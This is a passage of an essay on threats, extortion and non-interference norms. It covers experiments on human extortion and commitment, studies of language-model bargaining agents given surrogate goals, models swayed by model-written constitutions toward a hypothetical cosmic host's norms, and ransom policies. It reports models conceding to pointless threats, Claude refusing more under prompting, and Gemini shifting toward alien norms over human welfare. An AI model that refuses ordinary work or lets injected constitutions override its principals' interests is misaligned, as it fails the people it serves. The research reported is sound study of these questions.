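Yudkowsky's story *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, published in 2009 as the opening of *Three Worlds Collide*, shows how much suffering a norm of non-interference might allow. A human spaceship meets an alien ship, which sends over an archive of the aliens' culture. The crew learn from it that a parent may spawn a hundred children, of whom the adults eat all but about one. The children have full-sized brains and can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The practice began as a way of avoiding starvation, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means eating children. They now have the technology to prevent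 the extra births, but choose not to because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

These aliens aren't trying to extort anything and haven't harmed anybody outside their own society. Under the hands-off rule, or any purely territorial norm, the humans would have to leave them alone.

The argument for intervening is that the children never agreed to a norm between civilisations, and that it benefits the adults who eat them. Intervention might even succeed, since the reaction that powers the aliens' shields is ten times weaker than the one the humans use. A rule that forbids the crew to intervene seems to treat the children as their civilisation's property.

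The story also contains reasons for restraint. A psychologist in the crew warns against even trying to persuade the aliens, because they have no concept of forgiveness and would exterminate themselves if they came to believe that they had done something so terrible. The aliens also have stories in which decent people must wipe out monstrous species that don't eat their children. If any civilisation is allowed to intervene when it is certain that another is doing something monstrous, these aliens are allowed to exterminate humanity as soon as they are strong enough. A norm of non-interference would protect each species from the other.

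Bostrom argues more generally for humility, because our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, has no special reason to think it knows moral truths better than the average civilisation does. He compares us to someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train, who should respect the others' wish to keep the window open even if he is strong enough to close it. Outsiders can sometimes help in a war by providing aid or proposing a settlement, but clumsy meddling can do harm and draw them into the fighting. These are good reasons to be careful, but an open window is a minor matter, and it is much less obvious that humility requires standing by while others eat their children.

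Intervening would also give other civilisations leverage over humans. If humans fought or paid to save these children, they would reveal that they will act to protect children, and some civilisations might breed children to use as threats. To save only the children whose parents would have eaten them anyway, humans would need to distinguish them from children bred as threats, and a threatener would try to make the two look the same.

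Relieving suffering would conflict less with a norm of non-interference where no civilisation is involved. The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, has proposed "cosmic rescue missions", which would send probes to relieve the suffering of wild creatures on other planets. No one on such a planet could give or refuse consent on behalf of a civilisation, and nobody would be causing the suffering as a threat. Pearce's website, HedWeb, concedes that the idea has an air of science fiction.

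Tomasik calls it a nice idea but doubts it would do much good. Nobody has found life on other planets, and any that exists may be mostly bacteria and plants. Environmentalists might want to leave it alone, and others might not want to spend the energy unless they could also mine the planet. He worries more that a civilisation able to send such missions could also spread suffering. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured much more could run far more minds, some of which might suffer. Tomasik estimates about a 70 percent chance that human colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it prevents.

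If he is right, staying at home may prevent more suffering than going out to help. But this is an argument against colonising space, and a civilisation that has already spread can't use it to justify ignoring suffering it could relieve.

The rule also looks worse from the point of view of those who need help. Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, suggests that people may resist the idea that a more advanced species is watching Earth partly because it would be such bad news, since that species would be allowing even the most gratuitous suffering to continue. If a hands-off rule were the reason, everything that people and animals on Earth have suffered while it watched would be among the harms of protecting compassionate civilisations from threats.

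How much suffering a norm of non-interference would leave unrelieved depends on what causes most suffering. If Christiano is right that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, the norm would prevent most of the suffering at stake and leave little unrelieved. If most suffering has other causes, the norm would abandon many victims to protect a few.

A less restrictive rule would allow Bob to relieve suffering in other domains but never to give anything to whoever is causing it. Alice couldn't earn money by creating victims, and Bob could still take in refugees, try to persuade her, or free the victims himself. But she might create victims to distract him, or to draw his ships away from somewhere she wanted to attack. He could limit this by fixing in advance how much help he will give to distant victims and using it wherever it does the most good, so that new victims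 wouldn't increase the total. Some of the help would still go to Alice's victims instead of to others. If Bob can't get past her defences, and she won't listen to argument or let anyone leave, her victims would be no better off than under the hands-off rule.

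## Experiments with people and with language models

The theory of threats mostly assumes that both sides work out what is best for them and then do it. Researchers have tested this assumption on a small scale by letting people extort, refuse and punish one another for money, and more recently by giving language models imaginary threats to respond to.

### Refusing an extortioner

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a computer program. They didn't know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. In each round, each player got 30 cents if both cooperated and 10 cents if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 cents and the other got nothing.

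Half of the students faced an extortionate program. The harsher of its two versions never cooperated after the student had defected, and cooperated only 54 to 69 percent of the time after the student had cooperated. A student who always cooperated with it would have earned about 19 cents a round while the program earned about 37, and a student who always defected would have earned 10 cents. The program's rule works like a threat, though nobody announces one, because the student can only accept the smaller share or earn even less by resisting. The other students faced a generous program, which always cooperated after the student had cooperated and sometimes after the student had defected.

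The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. The harsher extortionate program earned about 19 cents a round, half of what it would have earned against a fully cooperative student, while the generous programs earned nearly 24 cents. Students cooperated with extortionate programs in 34 percent of rounds and with generous ones in 68 percent. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program refused to cooperate at all.

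The students lost money by refusing. Against the harsher extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percent less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

So people may refuse extortion because they resent it, even without a binding device. But refusing was cheap for the students, who gave up only about 38 cents for every euro they cost the extortioner. By contrast, if Bob refuses and Alice presses her button, he ends up $9,000 worse off than if he had paid and she ends up $1,500 worse off, so he gives up $6 for every dollar he costs her.

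Extortion did better in later experiments. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion scored higher than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortioners had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

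Human extortioners can succeed too. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion brought a substantial net gain when one player had more power than the other. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes an experiment that gave a bonus to whichever player finished ahead. Partners could discipline an extortioner by defecting, but the extortioners unexpectedly held out until their partners gave in. Like the other nineteen targets in the blackmail example, the bonus gave the extortioner something to gain from holding out besides what this partner might concede.

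Milinski points out in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, a review of these experiments, that refusing can discipline the other player only if the two will meet again. Such discipline does not help a target who expects only one enormous threat.

### Binding oneself in the laboratory

Many experiments on commitment use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, usually neither player gets anything. The responder resembles the target of a threat, since refusing hurts both players.

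In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), players could send a delegate to bargain for them. When the responder did this without the proposer seeing it, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. According to a summary in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), delegates whose incentives were visible helped whichever side sent them. A target of threats who lets a delegate decide whether to give in may therefore do worse than one who keeps the decision, unless threateners can see what the delegate would lose by giving in.

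Merely claiming to have a delegate is less convincing, because such claims are often false. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which proposers could say that a third person had chosen the offer, and responders could not check. A significant share of proposers made the choice themselves and blamed the third person. A threatener who knows that people do this has reason to doubt a target who says that someone else makes the decision.

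Chlaß and Miettinen ran an experiment with 288 students in Jena, who bargained over €12 for 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, only the responder could bind herself beforehand to a minimum share. A purely self-interested responder would have insisted on €10, leaving the proposer with the same €2 as no deal, but nobody did this. In another version, both players could bind themselves at the same time. Across the two versions, responders' binding demands averaged about €6.45, and the most common demand was an equal split. By the later rounds, almost every pair in these versions reached a deal, while pairs who couldn't bind themselves still failed to agree fairly often.

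This result is more encouraging than the 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, in which two bargainers try to claim nearly everything and usually end up with nothing. The students avoided clashes because most saw an equal split as the obvious demand. An obvious compromise is harder to see in the case of a threat, because the target thinks they owe nothing.

People may also make commitments that are too weak to hold. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum share and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Many chose a penalty too small to stop them from backing down, even though proposers conceded more to those who chose a large one.

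Huck and Müller's experiment gave evidence against Bagwell's argument that slight noise destroys the value of commitment. They divided 120 economics students in Berlin into three groups of 40, half of them first movers and half second movers. A first mover could commit to a tough move or choose a milder one. If the second mover gave way to the tough move, the first mover got 4.80 German marks and the second mover got 2.40. If the second mover didn't give way, they got 1.60 and 0.80. If the first mover chose the mild move and the second mover made the best reply, they got 3.20 and 4.80.

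First movers wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew a numbered chip, which determined whether the experimenters wrote a true or a false report on the outside. Second movers had to choose before opening the envelope. The group with perfect reports passed decision sheets across instead. Another 22 students later played a longer version with the least reliable reports.

| Accuracy of the report | First movers who committed in the first round | First movers who committed in the last round |
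|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise discouraged inexperienced players from committing, but they soon learned to commit because second movers believed the reports. Second movers read an unreliable report of a tough move 212 times and gave way in all but 16 cases. Huck and Müller suspect that boredom explains why commitment didn't increase in the group with perfect reports.

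Even with perfect reports, second movers defied about one commitment in ten, although this cut their earnings from 2.40 marks to 0.80. If threateners defied commitments that often, Bob would do no better by refusing than by giving in to a single threat. The experiment tested error rates only up to one in ten, so it provides little evidence about a target that needs threateners to misread its commitment less than once in a million times.

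### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A norm against threats needs bystanders who will punish offenders even when doing so leaves them worse off. The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people would do this in a 2004 experiment. One player had 100 points and could give some to a second player, who had none. A third player watched, and could spend points to take away three times as many from the first. About two-thirds of these bystanders punished people who gave away less than half, and they punished more heavily the less someone gave. But when the victims of unfair treatment could punish, they punished much more heavily than bystanders did.

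This suggests that many people will enforce a norm even when nobody has wronged them. But the observers had an easier decision than civilisations might face. Each observer knew exactly what had happened, had nothing to fear from the offender, and couldn't leave the punishment to another observer. Civilisations deciding whether to punish Alice might have to guess at her motives, and each would prefer that another civilisation punished her.

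Punishment can also sustain cooperation in groups, but it is expensive. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* describes a 2002 experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter, in which people could pay to punish group members who hadn't done their share in the previous round. Cooperation became stable, but the net gain was low after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished. A later study found that the gains from punishment outweighed these costs only after many rounds.

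Reputation offers an alternative. When rounds of the group game alternated with rounds of another game in which people needed a good reputation, they avoided free-riding to protect it. Relying on reputation is closer to refusing to trade with Alice than to attacking her. It works only if she will need partners later and they will have heard what she did.

### Small sums and large harms

The students in Jena took home between €5 and €14, and those in the extortion experiment averaged between about €18 and €27. With so little at stake, people can afford to act on resentment or curiosity. Someone who would pay €10 to avoid giving in will refuse when refusing costs €5. If the threatened harm were a million times worse than paying €10, the same person would have to value not giving in at about €10 million to keep refusing. Experiments like these can show that people dislike unfair demands, but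 not how many would refuse when the threatened harm is that large.

Another difference is that the person who refused in these games usually bore the consequences, whereas a target may be threatened with the suffering of others. She might give in sooner because she feels responsible for the victims, or hold out longer because she isn't one of them. Experimenters couldn't ethically test this by threatening real suffering on a large scale.

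### Language models and surrogate goals

Experimenters can test a language model on thousands of imagined threats, including ones they could never make against a person. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used such threats to test whether a model can adopt a surrogate goal, in this case stopping threateners from burning their own money. A model with this goal should concede as often to a threat to burn $100 as to a threat to spend $100 on harming the person it works for.

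Oesterheld and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected these by hand. In one, a dishonest company called ScamCo wants David, a restaurant owner, to pay for a listing in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a pointless threat to do something that matters to nobody, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas. They sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often the model would concede.

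In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to concede, which would have made the experiment trivial because a model that ignores every threat already treats ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Even strong models often conceded to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because people rarely make pointless threats in the texts that models learn from. For example, someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread probably has some reason to think the other person would mind.

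Either tendency could be a problem for an AI agent that bargains on somebody's behalf. An agent that never concedes has an unintended refusal policy, which won't deter threateners who don't know about it. An agent that concedes to pointless threats is easy to exploit, because the threatener doesn't need to find out what its owner cares about.

To get more varied behaviour, the experimenters told the models always to concede to highly effective threats and never to pointless ones, and gave them examples of both. The results are therefore good evidence about whether a surrogate goal changes a model's answers, but not about how models respond to threats without such instructions.

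### Three ways to give a model a surrogate goal

The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals to the model in a prompt and tell it to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. In the most successful version, the experimenters collected a model's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. Training it on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model, worked less well.

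The third method, scaffolding, used a program to put three separate questions to the model:

1. Does this scenario contain a threat to burn the threatener's own money?
2. If so, what would the scenario look like with an ordinary threat instead?
3. What should the target do in the rewritten scenario?

The model answers the third question without seeing the first two. If it knew that the threat was only to burn money, it might realise that nobody would be hurt and concede less often. As long as the first two steps work, its answers to surrogate and ordinary threats must match, because it is responding to the same kind of text. (In a variant, the experimenters also fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.)

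They then compared how often each model conceded to surrogate threats with how often it had originally conceded to ordinary ones, and averaged the squared differences. Chance variation in small samples inflates this average. If a model has a 50% chance of conceding to either kind of threat, the rates measured from 20 answers to each will still typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The experimenters corrected for this, which is why some of their estimates are slightly below zero.

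Fine-tuning gave the closest match, scaffolding was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left the models' responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting changed them considerably.

A surrogate goal should change an agent's behaviour only in response to threats. It should not, for example, lead an agent to spend its owner's money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To detect such side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which no one makes a threat but a model could prevent money from burning, such as when a bush fire approaches a house full of cash.

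| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in answers when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

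Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because it intervenes only when its first step detects a surrogate threat. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, do much worse on standard tests of unrelated knowledge and skills, apparently because Claude refused to answer more often. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on scores in these tests.

The comparison between the two better methods, fine-tuning and scaffolding, isn't quite fair, because the experimenters fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model often refused to rewrite threats, so its scaffolded version produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The good results for scaffolding come mainly from stronger models.

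Even a small difference between an agent's responses to ordinary and surrogate threats may lead a threatener to prefer ordinary ones. An average squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Suppose Bob's agent concedes to ordinary threats 50 percent of the time and to surrogate threats 47 percent of the time. An ordinary threat is then worth $250 to Alice on average, and an equally costly surrogate threat is worth $205. She will keep threatening Bob's money unless the surrogate threat is about $85 cheaper for her to carry out. A threatener who knew the agent well could also look for situations where the gap was unusually large.

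Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead concede slightly less often to ordinary threats, so that threateners would prefer to threaten the surrogate goal. But if a threatener failed to notice the surrogate goal, the agent would refuse some threats that its owner would have wanted it to concede to.

The experiment also had no threatener to choose between the two threats or decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so it tested only whether a model can behave as the theory requires. The models could only concede or refuse. A real restaurant owner might instead respond to rumours by advertising, and it isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues propose that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

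The experiment is even further removed from threats of mass suffering. Each model was instructed to work only for its user and to disregard what anybody else wanted, so the suffering of strangers mattered only if the user cared about it. The models were also responding to a story, so they gave up nothing by writing "concede" and faced no consequences for writing "refuse".

### What may have changed in newer models

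The study appeared in April 2026, but the experimenters did the fine-tuning two years earlier, on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Models have improved greatly since then, and there seems to be no comparable published test of how current ones respond to extortion.

The case for scaffolding should hold up best, because it depends on how the method works and not on the weaknesses of a particular model. Newer models are probably better at detecting and rewriting surrogate threats. They are also better at following complicated instructions, so simple prompting may now work as well as scaffolding. The tendencies never to concede, or to concede to pointless threats, probably depend on how a company trained its model, and could have disappeared or reversed.

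Scaffolding may be harder to use with agents that work on long tasks and remember what they have read. The method relies on hiding from the model, while it decides how to respond, that the original threat was harmless. This would be hard to hide from an agent that has spent a week corresponding with the threatener.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is planning to test current models for rash commitments. The tests will begin with chats, move on to negotiations in which models give instructions to other models, and then use more realistic simulations. The center wants to know, for instance, whether a model will endorse an irreversible commitment when a user asks for one, or commit itself without first gathering information it has the time and tools to find. The center thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how much it can learn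 about future systems from the results.

### Asking models about cosmic norms

Researchers have also begun to test how language models respond to Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host whose norms we should perhaps follow. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, an online essay from early 2026, describes 30 model-written stories that draw on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, a model had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms, whatever those might be.

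The models answered first without special instructions, and then after reading a "constitution", a long document about how a superintelligence should behave. To write the constitutions, the essay's author began with 37 principles based on ones published by the AI company Anthropic. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to each principle. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, the delegates included a Kantian, a consequentialist and a delegate for the cosmic host. A model then combined their proposals into two constitutions, one that treated the host as 10 percent likely to exist and one that treated it as 90 percent likely.

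Without a constitution, most Claude models leaned towards human welfare and most GPT models towards reducing suffering. Few models chose the host's norms. Among the leading companies' models, Google's Gemini family was the easiest to influence. Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 18 percent of the time without a constitution and 35 percent of the time with the 90 percent version. With the 10 percent version, it chose them less often than with no constitution. The 90 percent version moved Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points and moved GPT-5.1 slightly away from the host's norms.

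To test whether the models were responding to the argument or just to talk of aliens, the author tried a further constitution that left out everything cosmic and kept only the advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents adopted them too. Gemini 3 Pro moved towards the host's norms even more, by 25 points, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 26. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the argument. But the new constitution also dropped a rule that gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, which could explain some of the change.

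That rule mattered in the story "Empathy Engine", where following the host's norms meant keeping a machine running while trillions of simulated beings suffered. Several models chose to keep it running when they had no constitution but to stop the suffering after reading the 90 percent version. One model, Qwen3, argued that accepting such suffering would destroy the basis for cooperation between civilisations. Anyone who follows a noninterventionist norm faces the same choice whenever another party causes suffering in its own domain.

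In longer conversations about Bostrom's paper, models tended to recommend restraint, such as not broadcasting messages into space and not expanding aggressively. They usually argued that restraint would help our own civilisation survive, so their advice reflected caution more than respect for others. Gemini also warned that distant civilisations might use simulated suffering for blackmail, and that deferring to a cosmic host would create an opening for attack, which it called the "False God Exploit".

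These results are tentative. The author ran most tests only three times. With 30 stories, a shift of 17 points amounts to about five stories, and a shift of 3 points to one. Models wrote both the stories and the constitutions, so the results may partly reflect those models' habits. Reading a constitution may affect a model much less than training on it would. The author suggests comparing the results with those for a scrambled constitution of similar length. If the scrambled version shifted Gemini's results just as much, the reasoning in the original constitution could not explain the shift.

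A model's choice of the host's norms in a story is also poor evidence that it would leave others alone when interfering would benefit it. The project's website lists follow-up tests that use games to check whether the constitutions change how models act. One is the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by cooperating, but each is safer acting alone if unsure whether the other will cooperate.

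## What no-payment policies have done against kidnapping and ransomware

Experimenters can't threaten people with serious harm, but kidnappers do, and some governments have announced in advance that they won't pay ransoms. Hospitals and councils face a similar choice when criminals lock their computers and demand payment. These are the closest real cases to a policy of refusing to give in to threats of suffering, because the one who refuses is rarely the one who suffers most.

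### How the American policy began

In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the Brazilian government released 15 prisoners to get him back. The guerrillas soon kidnapped other diplomats and demanded more prisoners. Brazil released 40 for the German ambassador in 1970 and then 70 for the Swiss ambassador. The United States tacitly approved of such deals because it thought a host government should do whatever was needed to free diplomats it had failed to protect.

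In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. Its demands included the release of the man who had killed Senator Robert Kennedy. When a reporter asked about the demands, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The hostage-takers heard his answer on the news and killed both Americans and a Belgian official a few hours later.

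Jenkins, a RAND Corporation researcher who has advised on many hostage negotiations, writes in the essay *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) that Nixon's answer became general policy, though officials never compared it with the alternatives. According to the essay, their original aim was mainly to stop host governments from leaving the United States to negotiate with the kidnappers, not to deter kidnappings.

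The policy applies only to the American government. Families and employers may pay, and other governments may make concessions to free Americans. President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families for paying. Good Authority, a political science website, notes that families, employers and their insurers pay most ransoms. A kidnapper who knows the policy could therefore still expect money.

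Britain also refuses to make concessions. Ten countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, reportedly pay ransoms, though European governments often deny it. The table shows how often terrorist kidnappers obtained a concession, by the hostage's nationality.

| Hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| From the rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
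| From the ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The American figures may include concessions by other governments, and the earlier one also reflects the secret arms sales to Iran. Even after 2001, the gap between refusers and payers was smaller than their policies suggest. By the earlier break-even formula, a kidnapper who gets a concession one time in ten still gains on average if the concession is worth more than nine times what he loses from a refusal.

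### Whether refusing reduced kidnapping

The strongest evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared hostages from the United States and Britain, from the rest of the European Union, and from the ten paying countries. Their model assumes that monthly kidnappings vary randomly around an underlying rate, which can jump at dates estimated from the data. They then examined how kidnappers' past negotiating successes affected that rate.

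They found that these successes encouraged between 64 and 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26 and 57 percent more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), an earlier analysis, also found that past concessions did more to generate later kidnappings than violent endings or deaths did.

In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Horner (2016) quotes Sandler as saying that a government that gives in to get one person back will have roughly one more taken. Although the United States refused to pay, Americans were still the nationality that terrorists kidnapped most often, with 84 victims since 2001. Sandler argued that the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid.

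Two other studies looked for signs that kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay, and found little. Loertscher and Milton (2015), in *Held Hostage*, collected records of 657 kidnappings of Westerners since 2001, with 1,485 victims. They reasoned that if jihadist groups were targeting a nationality, kidnappings of its citizens should rise faster than those of Westerners in general, but they found no strong sign of this. Kidnappings of French citizens did not noticeably increase, although newspapers often criticise France for paying. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most, with 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and Britain with 137.

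Kidnappers may take whichever foreigner they can reach. In 2015, gunmen in Nigeria seized an agricultural engineer working in a field. When he tried to explain that he came from Argentina, they confused "South America" with "American". Criminal gangs also seize foreigners and sell them to terrorist groups, which decide what to do with them.

If kidnappers can't tell a French traveller from a British one, French ransoms make it more profitable to kidnap either. Total kidnappings would then rise without French citizens becoming more likely victims than British ones, which might partly reconcile the studies. Americans and Britons made up about 31 percent of New America's hostages. If everyone else always paid, someone who kidnapped Westerners at random would get a ransom 69 percent of the time, even if the United States and Britain never paid. At Alice's stakes, a ransom one time in three would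 be enough. But kidnappers' inability to tell nationalities apart can't be the whole explanation, because Brandt and colleagues also credit the American and British governments with preventing an increase in kidnappings of their own citizens.

Some kidnappers, like the fanatical groups described earlier, can get what they want even if the government refuses. Besides publicity, they can gain a shield against bombing and an excuse to kill hostages and blame an obstinate government, according to Jenkins.

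### What happened to the hostages

Refusing to pay ransoms seems to have made captivity much more dangerous. Jihadist groups killed 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of their other Western hostages, according to figures from Loertscher and Milton that Jenkins quotes. They killed 32 percent of their British hostages. New America found that 81 percent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain came home from jihadist captivity, compared with 33 percent of Britons and 25 percent of Americans. In Syria, the Islamic State released 14 of its 16 hostages from continental Europe, while all four of its American hostages died.

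Hatred of the United States explains some of this difference, but jihadists also regard France as a major enemy, and French hostages were much more likely to come home. The kinds of people who travel from each country might also explain some of it, since *Prisoners and Politics* (Loertscher and Milton, 2018) found that a hostage's occupation and nationality both affect the outcome.

After a failed rescue in 2010, the French government under President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French hostages who died in the period New America studied, 12 died after that rescue attempt. New America blames the change of policy, but at least five of the 12 deaths were connected with raids or threats of raids, so refusing to pay can't account for all of them. France also continued to pay ransoms, and jihadist groups were kidnapping more Westerners in those years.

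As a rough calculation, suppose the US government refuses to pay, and jihadists take 100 Americans and kill 47 of them. Paying might raise the number taken by 87 percent, the highest of Brandt and colleagues' estimates, and lower the death rate to 12 percent. The jihadists would then take 187 people and kill about 22. With that increase in kidnappings, refusing would save lives only if the death rate stayed above about 25 percent even when the government paid. That is possible if kidnappers kill Americans mainly out of hatred.

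This leaves out the captivity of the 87 extra hostages, and anyone whom terrorists kill with weapons they bought with the ransoms. It also assumes that 87 percent is the whole increase. If each payment leads to one more kidnapping, that kidnapping leads to another payment, and so on. With a death rate of 12 percent, by the fourth hostage the total expected deaths would exceed those from refusing once, if refusing would have ended the chain.

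### How kidnappers changed targets

In the early 1970s, Argentina's government took a hard line with urban guerrillas who kidnapped people, and the guerrillas turned to companies instead. They first demanded that companies pay for food for the poor, and later demanded cash. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When foreign companies brought their expatriate staff home, the guerrillas kidnapped local employees. Jenkins mentions that guerrillas in Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while those in Argentina could raise more from a single kidnapping.

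The Argentine government's refusal may have protected officials, but much of the danger moved to people whose employers would pay. Kidnapping declined after the military destroyed the guerrilla groups in a brutal campaign that also crushed peaceful opposition. By the mid-1970s, after mass arrests and torture, kidnappings had also declined in both Brazil, which had repeatedly given in to kidnappers, and Uruguay, which had refused to make concessions. Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on concessions. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

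More recently, foreign governments have been detaining Americans as bargaining chips. *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond* (2024), by the American security think tank JINSA, reports that the number of Americans wrongfully detained abroad rose from about four a year in 2001–2011 to 11 a year in 2012–2022. The United States was also bringing more of them home, which may have encouraged further detentions. But nobody has shown that these returns caused the rise, or that refusing to pay terrorists shifted hostage-taking from terrorists to governments.

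### Italy's frozen assets

After criminal gangs had kidnapped hundreds of people for ransom, Italy went further than announcing a policy and passed a law in 1991 that froze the assets of victims' families so that they couldn't pay. This resembles Schelling's suggestion that someone might escape extortion by having his assets legally impounded, but the state imposes the freeze on the family, after the kidnapping.

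Kidnapping for ransom almost disappeared in Italy, but it had been declining since the late 1970s, well before the law restricting ransom payments. Kidnapping had also become an election issue, the authorities were pressing the gangs harder, and the drug trade offered them another source of income. Vannini, Detotto and McCannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, conclude that limiting families' ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, though it may affect how long victims are held and how many die. Jenkins, however, says that bans on ransom payments in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect.

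Some of the recorded decline could also be due to families reporting fewer kidnappings. The law gave families a reason not to tell the police, because the state could freeze their money only if it knew about the kidnapping. A family that paid quietly might never appear in the statistics. There seems to be no good estimate of how many families did this.

Italy also changed its criminal penalties, which affected whether hostages survived. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015), a study of Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012, found that deaths became more common after Italy increased the sentence for kidnapping, because kidnappers then faced less extra punishment for murder. The trend reversed when Italy also increased the penalty for killing a hostage. A policy meant to deter threats can therefore make threateners more willing to carry them out, unless it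 also gives them a reason to hold back.

### Bans on paying for ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals data so that criminals can demand money for it. By the summer of 2022, two American states had forbidden public bodies to pay. North Carolina was the first, according to the National Governors Association's *The State of Ransomware*. The lawyers Elam and Wanger (2022) report in *Florida Follows North Carolina in Prohibiting State Agencies from Paying Ransoms* that Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022.

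North Carolina's ban is broader than Florida's. It covers the whole public sector, including courts, schools and the state university, according to the news site StateScoop. Florida's leaves out schools and universities but requires agencies and local governments to report an attack within 12 hours. North Carolina also forbids its agencies to communicate with the attackers. In The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments*, a state official said that paying encourages more attacks and doesn't guarantee that the victim gets its data back.

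There is no good evidence that either ban reduced attacks. CPO Magazine noted that very few real cases could show whether such bans work, and researchers interviewed by Government Technology doubted that the bans would work. Hunton's *North Carolina Becomes First State to Prohibit Public Entities from Paying Ransoms* recounts that on 8 April 2022 criminals attacked North Carolina A&T, a public university, and disrupted the wireless network and online teaching tools that students and staff used. One attack can't show whether the ban was working.

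Florida's exemption for schools would make a useful test of whether attackers take the law into account. If they do, attacks in Florida should have shifted from councils to schools, with no such shift within North Carolina's public sector. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

Britain is preparing to widen its ban on ransomware payments. Government departments were already barred from paying, according to Taylor Wessing's *The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed extending this rule to the entire public sector and to operators of critical infrastructure. It also proposed compulsory reporting of attacks and a system for checking other victims' payments in advance.

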